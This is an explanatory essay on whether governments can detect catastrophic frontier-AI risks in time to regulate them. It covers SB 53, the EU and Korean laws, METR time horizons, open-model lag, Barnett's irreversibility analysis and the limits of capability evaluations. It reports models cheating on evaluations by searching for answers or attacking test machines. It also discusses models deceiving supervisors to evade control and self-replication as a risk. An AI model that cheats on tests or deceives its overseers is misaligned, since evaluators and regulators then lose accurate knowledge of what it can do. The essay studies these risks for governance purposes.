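# Can governments recognise catastrophic AI risks in time to regulate them?

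## What the question asks

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, usually with more computing power than anyone has used before, and the models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Since at least 2021, researchers in AI governance (the study of how laws and institutions might steer the technology) have worried that governments might not notice a serious danger in such a model until it was too late to do much about it. They worry because the technology moves quickly, a model's abilities are hard to infer from its inner workings, companies know far more about their own models than governments do, and governments employ few people who could interpret the evidence. If they are right, the usual approach of watching a new technology and legislating once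 problems appear would fail in the cases where failure does the most harm.

### Frontier AI and the routes to catastrophe

Definitions of frontier AI vary. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from universities, think tanks and several AI companies, includes any highly capable foundation model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. (Developers train foundation models on broad data, and people can then adapt them to many tasks.) *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for size or computing power. Under either definition, somebody has to judge what a model might do before deciding whether it counts as frontier AI.

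California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation. Its text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation. Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned the same figure two years earlier as probably more than any model had used up to then. An advantage of this measure is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. But computing power is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do, since better data and better algorithms also raise performance.

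The easiest route to catastrophe to picture is misuse, in which somebody uses a model to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack computer systems on a scale that would otherwise require a large, skilled team. Anderljung and colleagues cite an early hint of this risk. Researchers had a narrow drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Making a weapon takes much more than a list of candidates. Still, running a model costs vastly less than training one, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build it.

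Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot correct it, for instance because the model deceives the people supervising it. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought it was unclear whether models would develop this way, but that it would be rash to rule it out. The World Internet Conference now lists loss of control, deception and self-replication among the main risks in its category of catastrophic and existential risks, but acknowledges that the conditions that might trigger them are still poorly understood.

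AI could also lead to catastrophe less directly, by speeding up AI research. In *The Closing Window*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) argues that a model unable to do great harm itself may still help to produce a successor that can. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it afterwards, so a model that does research well could drive progress without another giant training run. Barnett adds that this danger may be less apparent than the danger from a model with obviously harmful skills, which matters for whether officials would notice it.

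### Catastrophic, existential and "high-impact"

A catastrophic risk is a chance of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The World Internet Conference puts the two in one category, but they differ enormously in size, and a statute has to define how severe a potential harm must be for the law to apply.

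SB 53 sets a fairly low threshold for catastrophic risk. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Research acceleration is not one of the three, so it would count only once it led to one of them.

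One hard case is a company that has trained, but not released, a model that can plan and carry out a major cyberattack. SB 53 covers unreleased models, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes "development, storage, use, or deployment". But the cyberattack clause, unlike the weapons clause, requires that the model act without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a criminal or an intelligence service supervised at each step would therefore seem to fall outside the cyberattack clause, however large the damage.

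Several governments also regulate something with "high-impact" in its name, which sounds as though it ought to cover the case. Mostly it doesn't.

The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closest. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The unreleased model would almost certainly qualify. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models mainly begin when a provider places a model on the European market, so a company could have a qualifying model but few duties under the Act until release.

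South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines the phrase differently. In the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025), "high-impact AI" is AI that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights *and* that somebody uses in a listed area. The list includes energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, loan decisions and school assessment. A model that could black out a power grid is not high-impact AI under this definition unless somebody is using it in one of those areas. Legislators called the category "high-risk AI" until late 2024, according to Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). The older name was apt because the category's closest counterpart in EU law is the "high-risk" tier, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison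 of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) shows.

Korea does have a provision closer to the hard case. Article 32 of the same act places a separate safety duty on developers whose models pass a threshold of training computation, and officials described it as a world first, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The act therefore goes further than its "high-impact" rules alone, but the trigger is again an amount of computation rather than a finding that a model can carry out an attack.

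Korea's wording draws partly on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never passed. The bill at first left "high-impact" undefined, as the law firm Cassels pointed out, and in 2023 the government proposed to define it by seven classes of intended use. *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications* (Hemmadi, 2023) lists health care, policing, justice and employment decisions, content moderation and search among the uses. The amended text in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) limited "harm" to injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. An unreleased model with no intended use in the seven classes would not have counted as high-impact. The government apparently recognised part of this gap, since a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq describes a plan for separate rules on general-purpose systems such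 as ChatGPT, which might not count as high-impact. The bill and the proposed changes lapsed when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025.

In the United States, "high-impact" AI is defined in an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, reproduced in AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect areas such as civil rights, access to services, health or public safety. The memo governs only AI that federal agencies develop, use or acquire, and it excludes national security systems, so it does not address a private company's unreleased cyber model. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office, shows how the definition applies to hiring. It discusses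 whether an official has reviewed an AI-assisted judgement independently enough that it no longer counts as high-impact.

### What there is to recognise

"Recognising a danger" can refer to at least four findings, and evidence for one of them may be poor evidence for another.

- A capability is something a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in widely used software.
- A propensity is a tendency to misbehave, such as deceiving a supervisor without any instruction to do so. Anderljung and colleagues keep this apart from capability when they warn that a system with both the ability and the propensity to deceive could be extremely hard to control.
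- A threat is a capability plus a route to harm: somebody (or the model itself) who would use it, access to the model, and a target without adequate defences.
- An incident is an event that has already happened. The World Internet Conference confines the term to events with consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or lost property, though many engineers would want to count near misses too.

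A test before release can find a capability but can rarely establish a threat, because whether the capability does harm depends on who uses it and for what, which the developer cannot know in advance. Incidents are the easiest to prove, but some of the harm has usually happened by the time they are detected.

California's legislators moved along this list while drafting SB 53. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. In AGORA's text of the act, the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a "critical safety incident" under the clause on stolen weights only once it has led to death or bodily injury. One category still requires no injury. It covers a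 model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

### Who would do the recognising

In Britain, the United States and the EU, three bodies do most of the work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. Neither can order a developer to hold a model back. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, which since August 2026 has allowed the Commission to demand information, evaluate a model, require changes and impose fines.

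Other authorities hold narrower powers. Korea's science ministry can issue corrective or suspension orders and fine a company up to 30 million won. That is about $20,000 by Park's conversion, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but it runs no testing programme under SB 53.

### The argument

The case for pessimism has five premises.

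1. A danger from AI may develop faster than governments can respond.
2. The danger is hard to see in a model, even for people who test it.
3. The people who see it first, mostly inside companies, need not tell the government.
4. Public bodies lack the people to interpret what they do learn.
5. Regulation must wait until a government has identified the danger.

The conclusion is that governments may well regulate too late. The first premise compares warning time with response time. Warning time runs from the first detectable sign of a danger to the point at which nobody can prevent the harm, and response time is how long a government needs to detect, understand, decide and enforce. Opacity, secrecy and scarce expertise each shorten the warning time or lengthen the response time. Their effects are not simply additive, because company secrecy matters most when the company knows something. If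 a danger is so well hidden that the company's own engineers have missed it, a duty to disclose will not reveal it. The fifth premise is needed because the other four show only that governments will be ignorant, and an ignorant government can still require precautions.

This argument has no single source, but an early version appears in Whittlestone and Clark (2021), *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, published more than a year before ChatGPT. They argued that AI was developing too fast for traditional governance, that officials lacked timely information, and that occasional meetings of experts were too slow a way to get it. They wanted governments to measure AI continuously, partly to build skilled staff, and predicted that otherwise surprises would lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Their examples were facial recognition, deepfakes, biased systems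 and online radicalisation rather than mass casualties. They also rejected anything like the second premise, arguing that the policy problems of AI were not "inherently illegible" because the field constantly publishes data about itself. They expected officials to look only at what an ordinary customer could see, which would have missed the unreleased cyber model completely.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues made opacity central to the question. They argued that particular abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, that nobody can test for every task, and that users keep finding new abilities after release. They did not think any model deployed at the time had capabilities as severe as those they feared, so their argument was about the next generation of models. They also called for registration and reporting duties, because they thought regulators could not otherwise see how models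 were being developed.

More recent writers have questioned other premises. On secrecy, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that enforcement of the California law would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions. On expertise, the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. A country may have more or less skill than its published documents suggest. On timing, Barnett makes the starkest claim, that it may be impossible to know when governments are about to lose any ability to restrain AI development.

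Few of these authors support the fifth premise. Barnett wants governments to preserve their options now, whether or not they think restrictions are justified yet. Anderljung and colleagues included "could" in their definition of frontier AI because many of their proposed safeguards apply before anyone knows that a model is dangerous. The premise has some support, however, as a description of what legislatures do. The opening findings of SB 53 state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may be needed "at that time". But the same act requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, whether or not any particular model has been shown to be dangerous.

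## How much time governments have

### Warning time and response time

A government regulates a danger in time if the warning time is longer than the response time, which is the sum of five steps:

warning time > detection + reporting + interpretation + decision + enforcement

In the earlier case of the company with an unreleased cyberattack model, the first detectable sign might be that a half-trained version solves attack tasks that earlier models failed, 180 days before the company plans to publish the model's weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can download them and nobody can recall them, so the warning time would be 180 days. The figures in the table are guesses, used only to show the method.

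| Step | What happens | Days, with powers already in law | Days, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company runs its attack tests | 30 | 30 |
| Reporting | The company tells an agency | 15 | 15 |
| Interpretation | The agency repeats the tests and consults outside experts | 45 | 45 |
| Decision | The agency issues an order, or the legislature first passes a law | 30 | 365 |
| Enforcement | The company cancels publication and secures the weights | 20 | 20 |
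| Total | | 140 | 475 |

The government finishes 40 days early if the law already gives it the powers it needs, but 295 days late if the legislature has to grant them first, even though this legislature acts within a year. The government can also be late if the company doesn't tell the agency about the model. If the agency first hears of it from a journalist on day 100, the remaining steps take another 95 days, so the order takes effect 15 days after the model is published.

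Warning time starts at the first *detectable* sign, whether or not anyone is looking for it. A better test can lengthen warning time by making an earlier sign detectable, and a company that tests late uses some of it up. The sum is also right only if the steps happen one after another. A well-prepared agency could draft its order while its experts were still testing, though this would waste some drafts and probably cause some false alarms.

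### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

People worried about late regulation long before AI. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known statement of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument that people can avoid a technology's harms only if somebody knows that the harms exist or are coming while it is still possible to change the technology. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough to justify it, and by the time everyone can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow".

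Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time those problems were obvious, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly argues that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life.

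The dilemma fits frontier AI imperfectly. Early ignorance is less complete than it was for cars, because developers can test a model for some dangerous skills before anyone uses it, whereas nobody in 1908 could have tested how cars would affect city air. But delay is more serious for AI. Late control of cars was expensive but still prevented the next decade's pollution, while late control of AI may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

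To keep control possible, Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they turn out to be mistakes, a property he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which included keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. In the terms used here, corrigibility means a short response time.

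Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of the mistakes to come. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy thinks this problem can be overcome because knowledge comes in degrees. For example, forecasting the effects of an electric car in 1990 was much easier than forecasting those of the car in 1908. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This makes the dilemma hard to apply to AI, since a frontier model in 2026 comes late in one line of development and perhaps early in the next.

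Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the complaint that technology changes faster than the law. This differs from Collingridge's dilemma, which a legislature would face even if it could pass a bill overnight, because it would not know what to put in the bill. The law falls behind partly because lawmakers write rules for the technology and science of their day. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that a large share of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at high enough doses, and that most foods contain traces of such chemicals. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to allow it, and Congress did not update the rule until 1996.

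The institutions that could update old rules have also slowed down. US agencies must produce more and more analysis before issuing a rule, and some have largely stopped trying. Courts are slow by design. In the Microsoft antitrust case, a federal appeals court observed in 2001 that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Defenders of this slowness point out that an early rule can lock in an inferior technology and that law is partly meant to provide stability. Their argument is persuasive when a government can fix its omissions later, but much less so when the harm is irreversible.

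ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, applies the idea to AI and finds that the lag extends beyond legislation. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said an international standard on AI risk management took four to five years to write, which he thought far too long. Other participants worried that safety research was falling behind capabilities. If so, even a regulator that acted promptly might not know which safeguards to require.

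### How fast the models improve

The most widely used measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human needs. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

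*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR recalculated the doubling time using revised tasks (METR, 2026). It stayed at about 196 days over the full series, but was 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days counting from 2024. The old tasks gave 165 and 109 days for the same two periods, so some of the apparent speed-up is due to the new tasks. After METR's next update, in November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report by The Information that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about one working week.

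The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began about 63 months later, in August 2026. At the full-series rate, the horizon would double nearly ten times in that period, growing by a factor of about 900. The faster rates describe only recent years, so they don't apply to the whole period, but if a future law took as long, the horizon would double almost 15 times at the rate since 2023 and almost 22 times at the rate since 2024. California's SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect. In a year, the horizon would double between 1.9 and 4.1 times, depending on the rate, and so grow by a factor of between 3.6 and 17.

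Individual models show a similar trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. This 180-fold increase happened after the EU law was proposed and before the Commission's powers began.

The figure of 63 months overstates how long the EU needed to respond to concerns about general-purpose models. The Commission's original proposal had no rules for these models. Legislators added them during the negotiations and deliberately left a year between the start of the duties and the start of the enforcement powers. The figure for California is too low, because SB 53 followed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which legislators introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. Counted from the introduction of SB 1047, California's response took nearly two years.

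Danger does not rise in proportion to a model's time horizon. It may depend on whether the model can complete every step of a particular attack, in which case the horizon could double many times with little effect before one more doubling adds a great deal of danger. Whether the 50% success rate used to measure the horizon is high enough also depends on the crime. A hacker who can easily try again may accept those odds, but someone making a pathogen may not, because each attempt takes weeks and risks discovery.

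Time horizons also vary by skill. A note by METR (2026) on the measure's limits reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

The measurements are also noisy. As Lee points out, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or between 11 and 16 months of progress at the recent rates. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and had estimated the rest. In September 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. The November update added much longer tasks, but its title suggests that measurement is still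 a problem: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The noise matters more when governments have less time to respond. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that errors in the human times might inflate frontier models' horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, though the right cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% cut sets the trend back by half a doubling, or roughly two months. That makes little difference in a comparison with a law that took five years, but for an agency trying to respond within 140 days, it could determine whether a model has already passed a danger point.

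Forecasters have erred in both directions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee found that predictions she had made a month earlier already looked much too conservative. At the start of 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week, which would be about double that.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues the opposite, based on data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He points out that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can grade, while real work is messier. He is probably right about much office and research work, but it is less clear that his point applies to cyberattacks,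 because it is very easy to check whether an attacker has broken into a computer.

### The second clock: open models

The warning time can also run out because of what other developers do. Some companies publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that these open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and UK AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

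During the lag, a government can control a capability through the company that has it, for instance by ordering the company to limit who can use the model or which requests it answers. Such orders no longer suffice once an open model has caught up, because criminals can run the open model on their own machines and remove its safeguards.

Suppose the company in the earlier example starts selling access to its model on day 60 but never publishes the weights. An open model then matches it around day 180 if the lag is four months, or day 270 if it is seven. A government that needs 140 days to act gets between 40 and 130 days of useful control, and a government that first has to pass a law gets none. Defenders could use those days to find and repair the software flaws that the model exploits. To do more than delay the spread of the capability, the government would also have to regulate the developers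 of open models, who may be in another country.

A single figure for the lag is only a rough guide to how much time governments have. An open model can match a closed one on a set of tests and still do worse on a long, messy operation, which would give governments more time. The figures also compare only released models. If a developer keeps a model to itself for three months before release, the gap between the first sign and the open copy grows by three months, but the government benefits only if somebody tells it about the model. The lag could also lengthen if the developers of open models ran short of computing power or stopped publishing their best work.

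### Barnett's points of no return

Barnett asks when governments would become entirely unable to restrain AI development, even if they came to want to. He starts from a possible international agreement under which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the ban, and check on one another. He then identifies 15 developments, in four groups, that would wreck such an agreement, and classifies each development by how hard it would be to reverse.

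| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Ways of evading the monitoring of chips |
| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and models that gain ability by running for longer | Training spread across many small sites; failure of limits on research | |
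| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and copy itself without people | | |
| Politics | | Public dependence on AI and support for it; geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspection; weak deterrence |

The nearly irreversible developments all concern knowledge or software. Nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient way to train a model or be sure of having destroyed every copy of a file. A frightened public or a new government can remove even strong political obstacles, such as company lobbying. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for inspection. Under these treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

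Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, SB 53's threshold, had a dangerous skill, another developer could build its equal a year later with about 3 × 10^25 operations on the slow estimate, or less than 2 × 10^24 on the fast one. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers fewer of the models with dangerous skills each year, and lowering it subjects more and more developers to regulation.

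Barnett argues that governments should act before a dangerous model is trained, because a finished model needs so few chips that restricting its use is much harder. Training runs are easier to find because most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are still in relatively few large data centres. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a company that wanted to destroy a dangerous model would struggle to prove to a rival state that it had done so, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and repeatedly saves the weights. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would therefore have to monitor every group of chips that could run it, even small ones.

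Barnett's proposal is in some tension with Collingridge's advice. Collingridge preferred many small units because they leave society more room to change course, while Barnett wants the chip industry and the data centres to stay concentrated because inspectors can watch a few large sites. I think both are reasonable for the danger each has in mind.

Barnett does not give dates or probabilities, and the classification is his own judgement. He also defines "catastrophically dangerous" models broadly, including any that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor or that somebody could modify to do so. He analyses a near-total, internationally verified ban, and concedes that much of the monitoring would matter less to a government that relied on legal liability or on reports from companies. For example, a country could lose track of thousands of chips and still require its own developers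 to report incidents. The analysis is therefore strongest on which mistakes are permanent, and less informative about when governments lose the more modest powers that most of them are considering.

### Reasons to expect more time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society slowly, over decades. Developers can invent a better model quickly, but turning it into useful products takes longer, and hospitals, banks and government offices take longer still to reorganise their work around those products. Since most of AI's effects come from that last stage, governments would have years to watch for problems and correct them.

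This is a good argument about harms that spread through adoption, such as a health service coming to rely on faulty software. It is less helpful for the unreleased cyber model, because one criminal group can misuse a model without waiting for others to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a model is only one part of an attack, and that the best defences are outside the model, such as better-secured computers, which the same models can help defenders build. That seems right, but it requires defenders to have the model first and to use the lead well. Slow diffusion also doesn't protect against a danger that arises inside the company that built the model.

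A related argument is that the feared loop, in which AI speeds up AI research and so shortens every later warning, has not begun. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tested this using a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a highly tuned record. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. At best, AI was cheaper than human labour for budgets up to about $3,300, above which people did better.

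METR's November results also suggest that models struggle with tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, none of which its staff found useful. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

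But the same article mentions a heavily redacted METR study, also from November, according to which AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. Outsiders can't check that figure because so much of the study is redacted. It doesn't strictly contradict the contest result. Models may achieve little when working alone on a problem that people have already worked hard to optimise, yet save a large staff a great deal of time by helping with coding and experiments. Anyone who wanted to say in December 2026 that AI is not accelerating its own development would have to give a reason for discounting this study.

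A factor of two would not by itself be a runaway process, and METR's recent doubling times may already include some of the effect. But it could still matter a lot to governments. If faster research moved the publication date in the earlier example from day 180 to day 90, the government with powers already in law would be 50 days late instead of 40 days early.

Governments can act much faster than their ordinary legislation suggests. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, a long and far-reaching statute, within a week of its introduction. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after one crashed in Ethiopia. Comparing AI progress only with the five years the EU AI Act took leaves out such fast responses. The European Commission's new powers also mean that the EU does not need to spend another five years legislating for each new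 danger from a general-purpose model.

The Boeing case also shows how long officials can take to recognise a danger. The March crash was the second of a 737 MAX. After the first, in Indonesia more than four months earlier, the regulator issued a safety directive but let the aircraft keep flying. It had the power to ground the aircraft throughout, but officials' reading of the evidence changed only in March, and by then 346 people had died in the two crashes. In the earlier example, an emergency order that took 3 days rather than 30 would cut the response from 140 days to 113, but 90 of those days would still go on detecting the danger, reporting it and working out what the evidence meant.

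## What tests can and cannot reveal about a model

The first detectable sign that a new AI model is dangerous usually comes from a test. Developers don't choose a model's abilities the way engineers choose each beam of a bridge, so even they can't judge those abilities by checking a design. They have to train the model first and then find out what it can do.

### Why nobody can read abilities from the code or weights

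A language model consists of a program and its weights. The program is short by the standards of commercial software. It converts text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in layer after layer, and converts the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. Two models can run on the same program even though only one can break into a network, because their weights differ.

A model's weights start out random. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that would have made the model's recent outputs slightly better. The developer can watch the error rate fall, but the procedure doesn't produce a list of the skills the model has acquired. Inspecting the weights afterwards reveals little about those skills, because a frontier model has many billions of weights and each skill depends on a great many that also contribute to other skills.

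Some researchers try to reverse-engineer how a model produces its answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how an Anthropic model picks a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. But the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and each explanation covered one answer to one prompt. An official who wants to know whether a model can attack a power grid needs to know how it would respond to all the prompts that nobody has tried.

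### How an evaluation works, and where it fails

The practical alternative is a capability evaluation, which has five steps, each of which can go wrong. Testers work out how a model might cause harm (the threat model), build tasks that stand in for parts of that harm, try to get the model to perform at its best, score its attempts, and infer from the score what could happen in the real world.

Tests can miss a danger that the developer's threat model leaves out. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) found that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy assessed each model on its own. An attacker might use one model to find a software flaw and a second to write the code that exploits it, even if neither model could do both. The paper also warns of false negatives, where a developer with a narrow threat model puts a dangerous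 model in too low a risk class. Careful testing later would not correct the mistake, because nobody would have built a task to test for the missing threat.

Test tasks are usually simpler than the harms they stand in for. Much cyber testing uses "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute moved beyond adapting public puzzles of this kind because they were unrealistic, not very complex, and poor at representing defensive monitoring. It began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker has to work through machine by machine.

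Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They give the model suitable tools, switch off filters that would block an attack, and let it work for a long time. Results depend heavily on how much work they allow. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of short cyber tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a word or part of a word). On its cyber ranges, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks recent models would still improve with more. The lower limit lets testers compare models over time but leads them to underestimate what the newest ones can do.

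Scores can be too high as well as too low. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the computer that ran the test. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of test runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If staff miss a successful cheat, they credit the model with a skill it may not have. They can't rely on asking the model, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Staff therefore read the transcripts by hand, which delays the results. Cheating can even ruin an evaluation, and UK AISI notes that it badly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

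Even an honest score stops being informative when the tasks are too easy. This is why METR warns about time horizons above 16 hours. If a model succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks, METR's fitted curve crosses 50% success at a task length longer than any in the set, so the estimate depends mostly on the shape the analyst assumes for the curve. Models with true horizons of 20 and 200 hours could have almost identical scores.

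UK AISI had the same problem in the spring of 2026. The longest task in its short suite takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. Six tasks are too few to establish much about reliability, since a model that could solve 61% of such tasks would still solve all six about one time in twenty. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate a horizon.

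The last step, estimating real-world harm from a test score, requires the most judgement. A simulated company's defences may be weaker or stronger than those of many real companies.

### Why a failed attempt is weak evidence of inability

Suppose testers give a model ten attempts at an attack and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. A model that succeeds one time in ten would therefore fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. At the usual 95% level of confidence, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. A criminal who can run the model cheaply may need only a much lower success rate, since a 5% chance per attempt gives a better than 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

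That calculation assumes that the testers set up each task well. Models often fail for reasons that have little to do with their ability. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of UK AISI's six longest tasks under the 2.5-million-token limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed the limit.

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task under the test conditions, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't. Evaluations are therefore much better at establishing danger than safety. A developer that wants to show inability has to argue that the testers tried hard enough, with enough time and good enough tools, and that an outsider couldn't easily do better. In November 2024, UK AISI published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The argument can go out of date when somebody writes better tools for the same model, so the tests need repeating even if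 the model's weights never change.

### What government testers have found

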